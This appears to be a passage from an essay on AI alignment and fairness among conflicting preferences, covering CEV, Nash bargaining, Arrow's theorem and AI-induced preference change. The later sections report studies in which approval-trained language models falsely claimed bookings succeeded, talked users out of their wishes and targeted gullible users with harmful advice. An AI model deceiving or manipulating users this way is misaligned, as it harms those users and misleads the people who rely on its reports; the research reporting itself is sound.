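Many disagreements would shrink if people knew more. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill describe two people who disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Muehlhauser and Helm imagine that Johnny wants to worship Jesus and Abir wants to worship Allah. If neither being existed and both men learned this, their desires might move closer together. Other disputes come from reasoning errors that people would admit if someone pointed them out. AI should be good at settling factual questions and finding such errors, and it could let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years.

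Moorhouse and MacAskill still expect people to end up far apart. They compare reflection to walking. Two people who set off from the same spot and walk ten metres must still be close together, but after a hundred miles, even a slight difference in direction will have taken them far apart. If each step is in a random direction, their typical distance apart after $n$ steps each is about $\sqrt{2n}$ steps, which is 14 after a hundred steps and 141 after ten thousand.

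The comparison assumes that the walkers aren't heading for the same landmark, as they might be if there were moral facts that everyone could eventually see. If there are no such facts, Moorhouse and MacAskill think too many questions are left open for people to end up agreeing. Even two people who decided that only pleasure matters would have to agree on which experiences are best, out of a vast range that includes many nobody has ever had. People also reflect in different ways. One may trust intuitions and another simplicity, and they may differ in how far they are willing to move from their starting views. In future they might also redesign their own minds and take advice from differently trained AIs.

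Present agreement also results partly from social pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation after intense pressure from the American government. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

Some people might refuse to follow their reflective selves. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe someone who is buying their partner a birthday present but suspects that, after countless years of ethical thought, they would see no reason to favour their partner over anyone else. Most people would buy the present anyway. Hearing the arguments might not change their minds, just as a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE would not have seen why online privacy matters.

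Given these arguments, disputes about means will probably shrink, and disputes about what to do with very great power will probably grow. But the hopeful reply doesn't require people to settle the disputes about power. If Tomas and Olaf come to want different things as they reflect, an agent can try to give each man what he then wants. Such differences would be a bigger problem for CEV, because it acts where people's wishes agree. One person's wishes can also develop in different directions, as the two versions of Tomas show, and then it's unclear which version the agent should serve.

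### Letting people choose how to reflect

Under CEV, the AI should also extrapolate people as they wish it to, which seems to help here. Tomas might ask the helper to go by what he would think after a good night's sleep and a talk with Liv, rather than after reading a million books. This would protect him from being represented by a vastly expanded mind that he wouldn't recognize as himself. It also seems respectful, because the standard is his own.

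But Tomas may be as torn about how to reflect as he is about the money. Carlsmith adds that people's answers may depend on the weather or what they had for breakfast, and that it is unclear why wishes about reflection should overrule all other wishes. If the procedure Tomas trusted led to the conclusion that he should stop caring about Liv, he might sensibly decide that he had trusted the wrong procedure. Some people would also choose a bad procedure. For example, a man who wanted his helper to consult only the elders of his sect could stay misinformed for ever.

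It is tempting to say that he wouldn't choose the elders if he were wiser, but this only raises the question of which procedure makes someone wiser. Let $F(P)$ be the procedure a person would choose after reflecting by procedure $P$. We might look for a procedure that leads people to choose it again, so that

$$F(P) = P$$

In the inheritance example, the equation has at least two solutions. The Tomas who heard the impartial argument first is glad he heard it while his mind was still open, and the Tomas who heard the argument from love first is just as glad of that. A brainwasher could also satisfy the equation by making the victims grateful. Extra checking doesn't settle the matter either. If ten copies of Tomas thought about each step for a thousand years, he could still wonder whether a hundred copies would have found a mistake.

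Yudkowsky accepts that the regress has to stop somewhere. He writes in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum". The programmers must supply an initial definition of what people want, and it must be good enough to answer very complicated questions. People's extrapolated wishes can then revise or replace it. Different initial definitions might lead to different final ones, each the best by its own standard. Yudkowsky doesn't mind this, as long as the result is a nice place to live.

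The regress ends because somebody picks a starting point. This may be tolerable when human programmers pick it, since they share most of their values with the people they serve and would recognize a nice place to live. A mind that had reached the thin principle by itself would have to start from its own idea of how humans ought to reflect. Even if it applied that idea carefully and sincerely, it could arrive at a version of Tomas that nobody in the village would recognize.

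### Leaving people room to develop

An agent could also let people work out for themselves what they want, instead of trying to predict what they would end up wanting. It would keep Tomas safe, answer his questions, do what he clearly wanted now, and adjust as he changed his mind. If Carlsmith is right that people partly create their values by choosing, this is better than even a very accurate forecast. People would also keep their ice cream for as long as they liked it, and mistakes about what they wanted would usually be small enough to correct.

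But the agent has to act in the meantime. If Tomas is about to drink petrol because he thinks it is gin, the agent should obviously stop him. If he asks for a drug that would permanently remove his wish for company, the agent must decide whether taking the drug would be part of his development or would cut that development short. It can't wait and see, because afterwards he would be content either way. So the agent again needs some idealization whenever a choice is irreversible.

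The agent will also affect how people develop, even if it doesn't mean to. When Tomas asks what he should do with his inheritance, it has to mention one of the two arguments first. It could offer him both on the same page, or say nothing and leave the order to chance, but each of these might lead him to a different place. (*Changing people so that they are easier to satisfy* deals with agents that do this deliberately.)

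Room to develop doesn't guarantee that people will use it well. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that a few early decisions could fix the future before anyone has thought enough, or that competition could shape it without anyone choosing the result. They also mention ideas so catchy that almost anyone who considers them adopts them and can't give them up. Soares similarly fears that people could gain great power before they are wise enough to use it (see *How narrow the target remains and how much concern is enough*). An agent could guard against these dangers by slowing people down or keeping some options closed for a while, but it would then override their present wishes for the sake of what they might want later.

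People may also need the same space. If the sixty villagers build up a trade in dried cod and need a harbour for it, the forty can't grow old beside an untouched cove. An agent that wants to leave space for both groups has to decide how much each gets.

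## Fairness when preferences conflict

Sixty of the villagers want a harbour in the cove, and forty want the cove left alone. A helper trying to be fair could hold a vote, which the sixty would win. It could add up how strongly people feel, in which case the forty would win by 160 to 120. Or it could draw lots and give the harbour a 60 per cent chance. Each method treats the villagers equally in some respect, so an instruction to be fair doesn't settle whether the helper should build the harbour.

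### Nash's bargaining solution

One way to make fairness exact is to ask what bargain rational people would strike. The American mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can both gain by cooperating, and in effect set four conditions on their agreement:

- They shouldn't settle for one agreement if another would be better for both.
- If their situations are exactly alike, they should gain equally.
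- If they would choose an agreement from a long list, they should still choose it when some of the others become impossible.
- The result shouldn't depend on the units in which anyone measures their own preferences.

Only one rule meets all four. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be what the two parties get if talks fail, which economists call the *disagreement point*. Among the agreements that leave neither party worse off than that, the rule picks the one that maximizes

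$$(u_1-d_1)(u_2-d_2)$$

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack have no money but can swap belongings. Under the rule, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, each on his own scale, so the product of their gains is 60. If Bill kept the ball, he would gain 14 and Jack 4, and the product would drop to 56.

Now suppose two parties have 100 units of something to divide, and each values every unit equally. If both get nothing when talks fail and the stronger party's share is $x$, the product is $x(100-x)$, which is largest when $x$ is 50. If the stronger party could take 90 without any agreement, the product becomes $(x-90)(100-x)$, and the best $x$ is 95. The stronger party keeps its 90 and they split the other ten. For any disagreement point, as long as the result lies between 0 and 100,

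$$x = 50 + \frac{d_1-d_2}{2}$$

| If talks fail, the stronger gets | and the weaker gets | Stronger's share | Weaker's share |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 | 0 | 95 | 5 |
| 99 | 0 | 99.5 | 0.5 |
| 90 | −10 | 100 | 0 |

In the last row, the stronger party gets everything because it has threatened to leave the weaker one worse off than with nothing. Nash's original model excluded such cases by assuming that neither party could affect the other without consent. He extended the theory to threats in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). Under the formula, a threat that the other party believes improves the bargain for the threatener if carrying it out would hurt the other party more than it would hurt the threatener.

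### A partner who does not need the bargain

An AI that could run the economy without people would be in at least as strong a position as the stronger party in the third row. Gauthier argued that agents have a reason to keep their agreements, but even if the AI kept this one, humans would still get half a per cent.

Nash's rule also gives less to people who are easy to satisfy. Suppose a human and an AI are dividing 100 units, and both get nothing if talks fail. The human's satisfaction grows with the square root of their share, so 25 units satisfy them half as much as 100. The AI wants as many paperclips as possible and values the hundredth unit as much as the first. The rule then gives the AI about 67 units and the human about 33, even though neither has more power than the other.

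The obvious reply is that a fair bargain should start from somewhere else. A robber who takes 95 pounds out of 100 hasn't treated his victim fairly just because he could have taken them all. Rawls denied that justice could mean giving to people "according to their threat advantage". Otsuka (2025) notes in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* that Rawls instead measured the gains from cooperation against an equal division. Suppose cooperation would raise the total from 100 units to 120. Nash's rule gives the parties 60 each if they start from 50 each, but 105 and 15 if they start from 90 and nothing.

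This seems right about fairness, but it requires the stronger party to give up a lot. An agent that can take 90 by itself loses 30 by accepting 60, so it needs some reason to accept other than its own advantage. Humans often have one because they care about being fair. A mind that came to value "fairness" only as a way of striking good bargains would more naturally start from what it could take by itself.

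Even an agent that accepted equal division would have to know who the parties were. If the AI is one party and humanity is the other, the AI starts with half of everything. If the AI is one party among eight billion and one, it starts with almost nothing. (Copied minds make this harder still, as *Whose preferences count* explains.)

### Harsanyi's sum and the problem of scale

A helper that wants nothing for itself can add up other people's preferences instead of bargaining, as in the formula $W(x)=\sum_i w_i u_i(x)$. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi argued that it should. He assumed that each person's preferences, including those between gambles, are consistent enough for numbers to represent them, and that the helper's are too. He also assumed that the helper is indifferent between two prospects whenever everyone else is. He proved that, under these assumptions, the helper must rank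 outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities.

Some people reject one of these premises because of cases like this one. Tomas and Olaf are equally ill, and the helper has one dose of medicine. With equal weights, giving it to Tomas has the same value as tossing a coin for it, because one man recovers either way. Most people think the coin is fairer. The economist Peter Diamond made this objection in 1967. Defenders of the sum usually answer that people mind feeling that something is unfair, so the sum should already include this.

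The theorem doesn't fix the weights, which is a more serious difficulty for an agent among unlike minds. Suppose a field could become a park, worth 10 to Tomas and nothing to a digital mind, or a server hall, worth nothing to Tomas and 6 to the digital mind. With equal weights, the park wins by 10 to 6. But the unit behind the 6 is arbitrary. If we double all the digital mind's numbers, the server hall wins by 12 to 10. The digital mind would still make the same choices, even between gambles, so we can't tell from its behaviour which scale is right.

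People can roughly compare each other's feelings. If Tomas weeps over the field and Olaf shrugs, their neighbours conclude that it matters more to Tomas, because they know how much they would have to care about something to weep over it. A digital mind may have no equivalent of weeping, or may display tears on a screen whenever that helps it get the field.

One common remedy is to give every mind's worst outcome a score of 0 and its best a score of 1. On this scale, getting a field would add very little to the score of a mind whose best outcome is a galaxy full of paperclips, but it would take a mind that wanted only that field from 0 to 1. This would favour minds with narrow wants, and someone designing a mind could exploit that.

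Nash's rule avoids the problem, since doubling one party's numbers doubles every product, so the same agreement still has the highest product. If Tomas and the digital mind both get nothing when talks fail, the rule gives each of them an even chance of the field. But because the rule never compares one mind's preferences with another's, it would also give them even chances if Tomas would die without the park and the digital mind only slightly preferred the hall.

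### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow thought that adding one person's utility to another's made no sense even among humans. He therefore asked how far a group could get with nothing except each member's ranking of the options. Suppose the village has to choose between the harbour, the jetty and building nothing, and leaves the decision to three people:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
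|---|---|---|---|
| Hanne | Harbour | Jetty | Nothing |
| Tomas | Jetty | Nothing | Harbour |
| Olaf | Nothing | Harbour | Jetty |

Hanne and Olaf prefer the harbour to the jetty, Hanne and Tomas prefer the jetty to doing nothing, and Tomas and Olaf prefer doing nothing to the harbour. Whatever they choose, two of the three would rather have something else. If they vote on two options at a time, the result depends on the order. If they start with the harbour and the jetty, the harbour wins and then loses to doing nothing. If they start with the jetty and doing nothing, the jetty wins and then loses to the harbour. A helper that ran these votes could get any result it liked by choosing the order, without miscounting.

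The French philosopher Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. Arrow showed in 1951 that it isn't a peculiarity of majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions on a method of combining rankings in their usual modern form:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the method works whatever rankings people have.
- *Social ordering*: it always produces a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
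- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking puts it higher.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is nobody whose strict preferences the group's ranking always follows.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: how the group ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two.

If there are more than two options, every method breaks at least one of the five conditions for some set of rankings, and someone has to choose which condition to give up. So an agent can't collect everybody's rankings and leave the rest to a neutral procedure.

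There are several ways to resolve such conflicts. Sometimes people's rankings have enough in common for majority voting to work. If the village is deciding only how long to make a breakwater, and each person likes a length less the further it is from their favourite, the middle voter's favourite will beat every other length. This works for questions that everyone judges on a single scale, such as length or cost, but not for the three options above, which people judge by different criteria.

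Another way out is to give up independence. In a Borda count, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. Suppose three voters rank the harbour first, the jetty second and nothing third, while two rank the jetty first, the harbour second and nothing third. The harbour wins by 8 points to 7. But if the two who favour the jetty pretend to like the harbour least, the harbour drops to 6 and the jetty wins. An agent that could read minds would be harder to fool, but the points would still depend on which options are on the list, and a very inventive agent could think of millions.

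The agent could also use information about how strongly people feel, which Arrow's framework leaves out. This is probably the best answer for many human disputes, since rough comparisons are often good enough. Even if the comparison were off by a fifth, the forty villagers' attachment to their parents' resting place would still count for more than the other sixty's wish for a harbour. But comparing strength of feeling raises the problem of scale again, and that problem is worst for the unlike minds that the hopeful reply is about.

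### Sen's prude and lewd

The economist Amartya Sen showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that weak Pareto, Arrow's unanimity condition, can conflict with even a very small amount of personal freedom. Weak Pareto looks like the safest of Arrow's five conditions, because it is hard to see who would object when everyone prefers one thing to another.

In his example, two men have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The first, whom Sen calls Prude, would like nobody to read it. Failing that, he would rather read it himself than expose the other man to it. The second, Lewd, would most like Prude to read it, would next like to read it himself, and would least like it to go unread. Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) follows a planner who wants to leave each man's reading up to him:

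1. Between Lewd reading the book and nobody reading it, Lewd should decide, and he wants to read it.
2. Between Prude reading it and nobody reading it, Prude should decide, and he doesn't want to.
3. So the planner ranks Lewd's reading it above nobody's reading it, and that above Prude's reading it, and gives the book to Lewd.
4. But both men would rather that Prude had it.

If the planner follows their shared preference, Prude gets a book he would rather not read. Sen proved that no rule can always both respect unanimous preferences and give at least two people the final say over one personal matter each.

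The conflict arises because each man cares so much about what the other reads. Carlsmith discusses these meddling preferences. If the agent ignored them, it could respect both men's choices and nobody would have grounds for complaint, but it would then be deciding which preferences deserve to count. Some philosophers, following Mill, would instead seek unanimous support only when choosing a general code of rights, and let people live by it even when everyone would prefer a different outcome in a particular case.

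The two men might also make a deal in which Prude reads the book and Lewd agrees not to. This would satisfy both of them, and a liberal needn't object to a voluntary contract. But Prude would be tempted to stop reading once Lewd left, and someone would have to watch him read to enforce the deal.

The conflict Sen identified seldom arises in ordinary life, since most people don't care that much about what their neighbours read. But it matters for the hopeful reply, because it means that "give people what they want" and "let people run their own lives" can't both be absolute, so a mind that had agreed to "respect" people would have to know which one took priority.

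### Who stands behind the veil

Harsanyi and Rawls both looked for fair rules by imagining someone who chooses without knowing who they will be. Harsanyi's chooser knows what everyone wants but not which person he is. If he thinks he is equally likely to be anyone, he picks the arrangement with the highest average utility. Rawls's choosers don't even know their own values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, they therefore try to secure what Rawls called primary goods, such as rights, opportunities and income, which they will need whatever they care about. Rawls argued that they would first guarantee everyone equal basic liberties and fair opportunities, and then make the worst-off group as well off as possible.

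Harsanyi's chooser would accept the jetty in Olaf's bay because people would gain from it on average, but Rawls's choosers would refuse it because any of them could turn out to be Olaf.

Rawls objected that a chooser who takes everyone's present desires as given will build the existing society's faults into the rules. In a segregated country, the majority's racial prejudices would count in favour of racist laws. Keeping the choosers ignorant of everyone's desires prevents this, but it also keeps them from knowing that people value chamber music or the cove. Thick values like these would survive only if people used their rights and income to look after them once the rules were chosen.

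Both versions depend on whom the chooser might turn out to be. If eight billion humans shared the world with a trillion digital minds, someone equally likely to be any of them would have less than a 1 per cent chance of being human. If he chose the world that was best on average, he would choose one that suited digital minds. Rawls's concern for the worst off might protect humans better, but his choosers represent free and equal citizens with a sense of justice, which may leave out chickens and paperclip makers. His list of goods also suits humans better than it suits a paperclip maker, which would have more use for steel than for freedom of conscience.

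A powerful agent that already knows who it is may also see no reason to step behind the veil. Rawls did not think the imaginary agreement bound anyone by itself. He thought it helped people work out the consequences of convictions they already held, such as that nobody deserves fewer rights for being poor. That gives humans a good reason to take the agreement seriously, but a mind without those convictions would lack it.

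### A universe for each person

Fairness would be much easier if people with conflicting preferences didn't have to share a world. In *Personal Universes*, Yampolskiy (2019) assumes that an AI can already find out what each person values, and suggests that it build each person a separate simulated universe to match. People could enter as software copies, or stay in their bodies while robots looked after them. A universe could be dangerous, difficult or unfair if its owner wanted that, and it might have an undo button.

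This arrangement would remove many conflicts. Olaf could have a bay to himself, and the village could have both a harbour and an untouched cove. Alicia's neighbours would never know what she was listening to. Yampolskiy argues that every agent would be better off except those who want others to be worse off. He admits that some people with extreme wishes might try to sabotage other universes or the real world.

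But people can want something other than their own private universe without wishing anyone harm. The forty villagers scattered their parents' ashes in a particular cove, and even a perfect copy of it wouldn't contain those ashes. Tomas wants to be a good father to Liv. If his universe contains an unconscious imitation of her, he isn't being a father to anybody. If it contains a conscious copy, she has her own preferences, and the universe has to suit two people. The real Liv might join him, as Yampolskiy allows people to share a universe and to leave it through what he calls a "divorce" option. But they would have to compromise on what the universe was like, and when Liv was sixteen they might disagree about whether she could leave.

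Yampolskiy suggests that people would probably be best off forgetting that they live in a simulation, to avoid the distress of feeling that nothing around them is real. Forgetting might make Tomas feel better about the imitation, but he wanted Liv and still wouldn't have her. His own preferences would be a reason not to do this to him.

The universes would also need computing power. Yampolskiy leaves it to a superintelligence in the real world to share out resources between them, so it would have to decide how much each person got and how much to keep for itself. If people wanted only a modest amount, it could probably satisfy everyone. If some wanted as much as possible, the problem of the 100 units would arise again.

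### Trade and threats

People who share a world but value different things can also both gain by trading. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of Annie, who cares a lot about recycling, and Bob, who cares a lot about litter. If Bob agrees to recycle and Annie agrees to stop littering, both think the world has improved. Neither has to change their values, and nobody has to measure whose concern is greater.

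On a larger scale, suppose most people want a good life of a familiar kind, and a small group wants as much happiness as possible, wherever it is. If the majority had the Milky Way and the small group had every other galaxy within reach, each would get nearly everything it wanted. Two groups might even share the same resources. One that cared only about bliss and one that cared mainly about wisdom could create a society of people who were both blissful and wise. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that superintelligent advisers could find far more such deals than people do now, and could make contracts nobody could break.

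Trade works best between people who want different things. Two groups that worship different gods have a lot in common, but each may want every temple in the universe for its own god, and there may be no service that would satisfy both. An environmentalist could make a better deal with either of them. Groups that would keep wanting more galaxies, however many they had, also have little to offer one another. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore think timing matters. Many people today mostly want things they would soon have enough of, so a bargain now could give them most of what they want using few resources. Once they were extremely rich, they might want more of whatever was left.

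In a trade, people's wishes also count only as far as they have something to offer. The forty villagers care more about the cove than the sixty care about the harbour, so they could probably get the sixty to agree by offering them a share of their catch. If the forty had no boats, they would care just as much but have nothing to offer. Humans who depended on an AI for everything would be in the same position unless the AI had first granted them some property.

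Moorhouse and MacAskill warn mainly about threats. Suppose Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't care about them at all. She could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he gives her his resources. If he gives in, she spends them on things he considers worthless. If he refuses, she may carry out the threat. Either way, he will probably think the world would have been better without her. A trade leaves both sides better off by their own standards, but Alice's threat works by worsening Bob's disagreement point, which is the outcome if they don't reach a deal.

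If even a few threats were carried out, the harm could outweigh the gains from a lot of successful trading, because many people think that terrible suffering matters more than an equal amount of happiness. Suffering may also take fewer resources to produce than happiness. People with good values might be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of what they own to those with fewer scruples. A law against extortion seems the natural remedy, but Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that all sides would agree to one or that it would last. They say they haven't studied the problem in depth, and others have published little on it, partly for fear of giving people ideas.

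An agent that adopted the thin principle would be in Bob's position. If it cared about what humans wanted, a rival that cared only about paperclips could extort resources from it by threatening humans. Such threats would gain the rival nothing if the agent were indifferent to humans. The agent could resolve never to give in, which would make threats pointless. But the rival might not believe this until it had tested the agent, and humans would suffer in the test.

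## Changing people so that they are easier to satisfy

The dispute over the harbour would disappear if the forty villagers stopped caring about the cove. Suppose the helper could put something in the drinking water that made them forget what the cove meant to them and look forward to the harbour as eagerly as everyone else. Building it would then satisfy all hundred villagers, and nobody would have to bargain, vote or draw lots.

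In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, the philosopher Alexandra Zinke points out that we can satisfy a preference by changing the world to fit it or by changing the preference to fit the world. Changing the preference is sometimes the kind thing to do. In Zinke's example, a teenager called Ann longs to be a pop star but sings terribly, and no lessons will help. A loving parent might try to interest her in painting or sport. Later, Ann wants a honeymoon in the mountains, her husband wants the sea, and they can afford only one trip. A friend who persuades one of them to prefer the other's choice helps them both.

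This is a serious problem for the hopeful reply, though. If the agent could remove people's wish to hear string quartets for less than it would cost to build a concert hall, the rule "give others what they want" would give it no reason to build the hall. Importing people's values works only as long as people keep them.

### When the preference is part of the situation

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, described the problem mathematically. At each time $t$ there is a state of the world, $s_t$, and a state of the person, $\theta_t$, which covers preferences, beliefs and moods. The agent's action $a_t$ can affect both:

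$$(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}) \sim T(s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

The person values events according to a reward function $R_\theta$, and $\theta$ can change, so the same event can be worth different amounts to them at different times. An agent that adds up the person's satisfaction therefore has to determine which $\theta$ to use.

Take Olaf, who lives in his bay to be alone. An empty bay is worth 3 to him each year. If the helper builds the jetty and fills the bay with visitors, the first year is miserable for him and counts as −10. But suppose the helper knows that by the second year the company will have changed him, and that he will then value a busy bay at 6 a year. Over ten years, the totals are:

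| Whose preferences judge each year | Leave the bay empty | Build the jetty | Better plan |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Olaf's at the start | 30 | −100 | Leave it empty |
| Olaf's in that year | 30 | 44 | Build |
| Olaf's at the end | 30 | 60 | Build |

If the helper goes by what Olaf wants in each year, the answer also depends on how far ahead it plans. Over $n$ years the jetty is worth $6n-16$ and the empty bay $3n$, so a helper that plans five years ahead leaves him alone and one that plans six years ahead builds. (These sums assume that the solitary Olaf and the sociable Olaf use the same scale, which is as doubtful as it is for two different people.)

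### Initial, current and final preferences

Judging each moment by the person's preferences at the time can reward an agent for changing those preferences, though the standard seems natural because that person is the one affected. In Carroll and colleagues' main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He values the first one at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later one at 100. Over three or more steps, the agent does best by converting him and continuing to show him conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues argued that recommender systems trained on clicks have a similar incentive, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

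They also proved a general result for a simple case in which someone's preferences can change once and never change back. If the person's average long-run satisfaction would be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, an agent that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about. Making the agent short-sighted isn't a reliable fix, because that would encourage it to use clickbait, which pleases users at once but disappoints them later.

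An agent that goes by *final* preferences has even more freedom, because the person's earlier objections don't count. It would build Olaf's jetty however short the period. Carroll and colleagues compared this to the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, in which people judge a reply after it has affected them.

Serving people's *initial* preferences would protect Olaf, but it can also trap people. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the agent met him, the agent would pull him back into conspiracy theories whenever he began to recover. An agent that serves initial preferences may also change people. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he will hate being one. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him to become a poet and to remain one.

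Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives. One followed the preferences people would have developed without the AI, and another followed a single privileged set of preferences, as coherent extrapolated volition does. Each of the eight could lead to objectionable influence or make the AI too cautious to be useful. The most cautious objective allowed a plan only if every version of the person that the AI could bring about would like it at least as much as the AI doing nothing. In Bob's case, that rules out every plan except doing nothing.

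The numbers also leave out why Olaf wants to be alone, which most people would want to know. Suppose he moved to the bay when his wife died, and avoids company out of grief. The first year of visitors is painful, and afterwards he is glad they came. The table is the same, but many people would now think the helper had done him good. Carroll and colleagues likewise point out that a different story about Bob, with the same mathematics, can make the influence look desirable. To tell the two cases apart, the helper needs to know Olaf's reason for wanting to be alone and whether it is a good one, and the thin principle doesn't help it judge reasons.

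### Whether preference utilitarianism can object

A preference utilitarian might say that drugging the water is wrong because people also have preferences about their preferences. Ann wants to be a pop star, and she also wants nobody to tamper with that ambition. Zinke replies that the agent only has to work from the top down. If it removes Ann's wish that nobody interfere before it removes the ambition, it never acts against a wish she still has.

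Zinke imagines an extreme case, a "preference adjustment machine" that deletes every unsatisfied preference and creates an extremely strong preference for whatever is true. If the Amazon contains an even number of fish, everyone connected to the machine passionately wants the number to be even. Nobody could be more satisfied, so a preference utilitarian seems obliged to connect everybody.

Zinke considers a rule that would avoid this, which is to satisfy the preferences people already have and change them only when satisfying them is impossible. The rule gives sensible answers about the pop star and the honeymoon. But the reasons for adopting it are about autonomy and forming one's own wishes, and it is not obvious how a theory that values only satisfied preferences could account for these.

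Utilitarians could instead hold that unsatisfied preferences are bad but that new, satisfied ones add nothing. This would remove any reason to create wishes about fish, but the machine would still delete every wish that was hard to satisfy. They could also count past wishes, so that the forty villagers' wish to preserve the cove would still weigh against the harbour after they had forgotten it. This is more promising, and many people think about the wishes of the dead this way, but enough new wishes could outweigh the old one. Finally, they could forbid such changes because people with the power to make them would abuse it. That is a good reason to distrust humans, but a weaker reason to restrain an agent that really could predict the results.

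So Zinke seems right that the objection has to come from outside the theory. An agent that had agreed only to satisfy preferences would need another principle about which ways of satisfying them are allowed.

### Learning to want less

People often adjust their wishes to what they can get. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster called such preferences *adaptive*. His example was the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguished adaptive preferences from the results of deliberate self-improvement, because the fox doesn't choose to stop wanting grapes and isn't aware of the change. The change also differs from learning something about grapes, since the fox would probably want them again if the branch came down.

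Amartya Sen thought that adaptation made satisfaction a poor measure of how well someone's life was going. People who have been poor or powerless for a long time may learn to take pleasure in small mercies and stop wishing for more. Sen's best-known evidence is a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. In the survey, 48.5 per cent of widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows, who were one of the most deprived groups in the country. Sen concluded that we should look instead at what people are able to do and be.

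A helper could exploit adaptation without drugs by letting the cove silt up over thirty years and waiting for the forty to stop minding. But an agent that disregarded every adapted preference would go wrong too. An old sailor who can no longer go to sea and comes to love carving model boats is not deceived, and it would be insulting to tell him that he doesn't really like carving. Elster's question of whether the old wish would return helps in many ordinary cases, but a powerful enough agent could make the change permanent, and then the wish wouldn't return.

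### Training on users' approval

Language models can learn to try to change what people want when they can't provide it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get a thumbs-up from users simulated by other language models. They used 128,000 different openings for four kinds of conversation, in which users talked about their troubles as if to a therapist, asked for help with a booking, wanted advice about a risky choice, or asked about politics.

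Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The model encouraged users to take drugs if they said they wanted to. When the booking system failed, it told users the booking had gone through, which they couldn't check. The researchers then had a second model remove dishonest conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but when the assistant couldn't book a trip, it learned to talk people out of wanting it, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

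In another version, only 2 per cent of the therapy users were gullible enough to reward bad advice. The model learned to recognize them from their descriptions, gave them harmful encouragement, and treated the others properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely detected this behaviour. Adding ordinary safety examples did not help much, even when they made up three quarters of the training data.

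Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so their experiment doesn't measure how common such users are. It does show that training on approval can teach a model to find the few people whose approval is easiest to get. The models were far weaker than current ones, but the incentive comes from the feedback, and stronger models would probably exploit it more effectively.

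### Measurements with real people

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that might lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really theirs, or act against their values. Severe cases of the most common kind, false beliefs, made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some people sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

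A British trial tested whether AI can change what people want. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. By adjusting the model's internal activity, the researchers made some versions warm and eager for a relationship and others cool and formal. At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet those who had talked to a warm version felt sadder when conversations ended and scored about 6 points higher on intention to seek AI companionship. The warm versions did not measurably improve their emotional or social health.

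Across the whole trial, 23 per cent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. This resembles, in a very mild form, another of Parfit's examples, in which someone injects you with an addictive drug, so that you wake every morning with an intense desire for more, and then gives you as much as you need. Your desire is satisfied every day, but your life is no better. An agent that counted satisfied desires would regard both the drug and the warm chatbot as successes.

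When people come to want an AI more, they can also become less interested in other people. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, ran a 28-day study with OpenAI of 981 people. Daily conversations shifted people's preferences away from humans and towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal. In the team's shorter experiments, talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one again, even if they had asked for a human. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a similar effect for flattering chatbots in a three-week study.

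Other results suggest people are harder to change than this might imply. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) studied 3,160 people, some of whom used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved other participants' attitudes by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those are shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 92 per cent of 530 people agreed that their own description of how an AI should behave, written about 22 months earlier, still matched their preferences, though they may not have noticed gradual changes in those preferences.

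Today's systems seem able to shift people's attachments and habits a little within a month, and how they do it matters a great deal. A far more capable agent that controlled people's surroundings for decades would have many more ways to try to change them.

### Consent that the asker has produced

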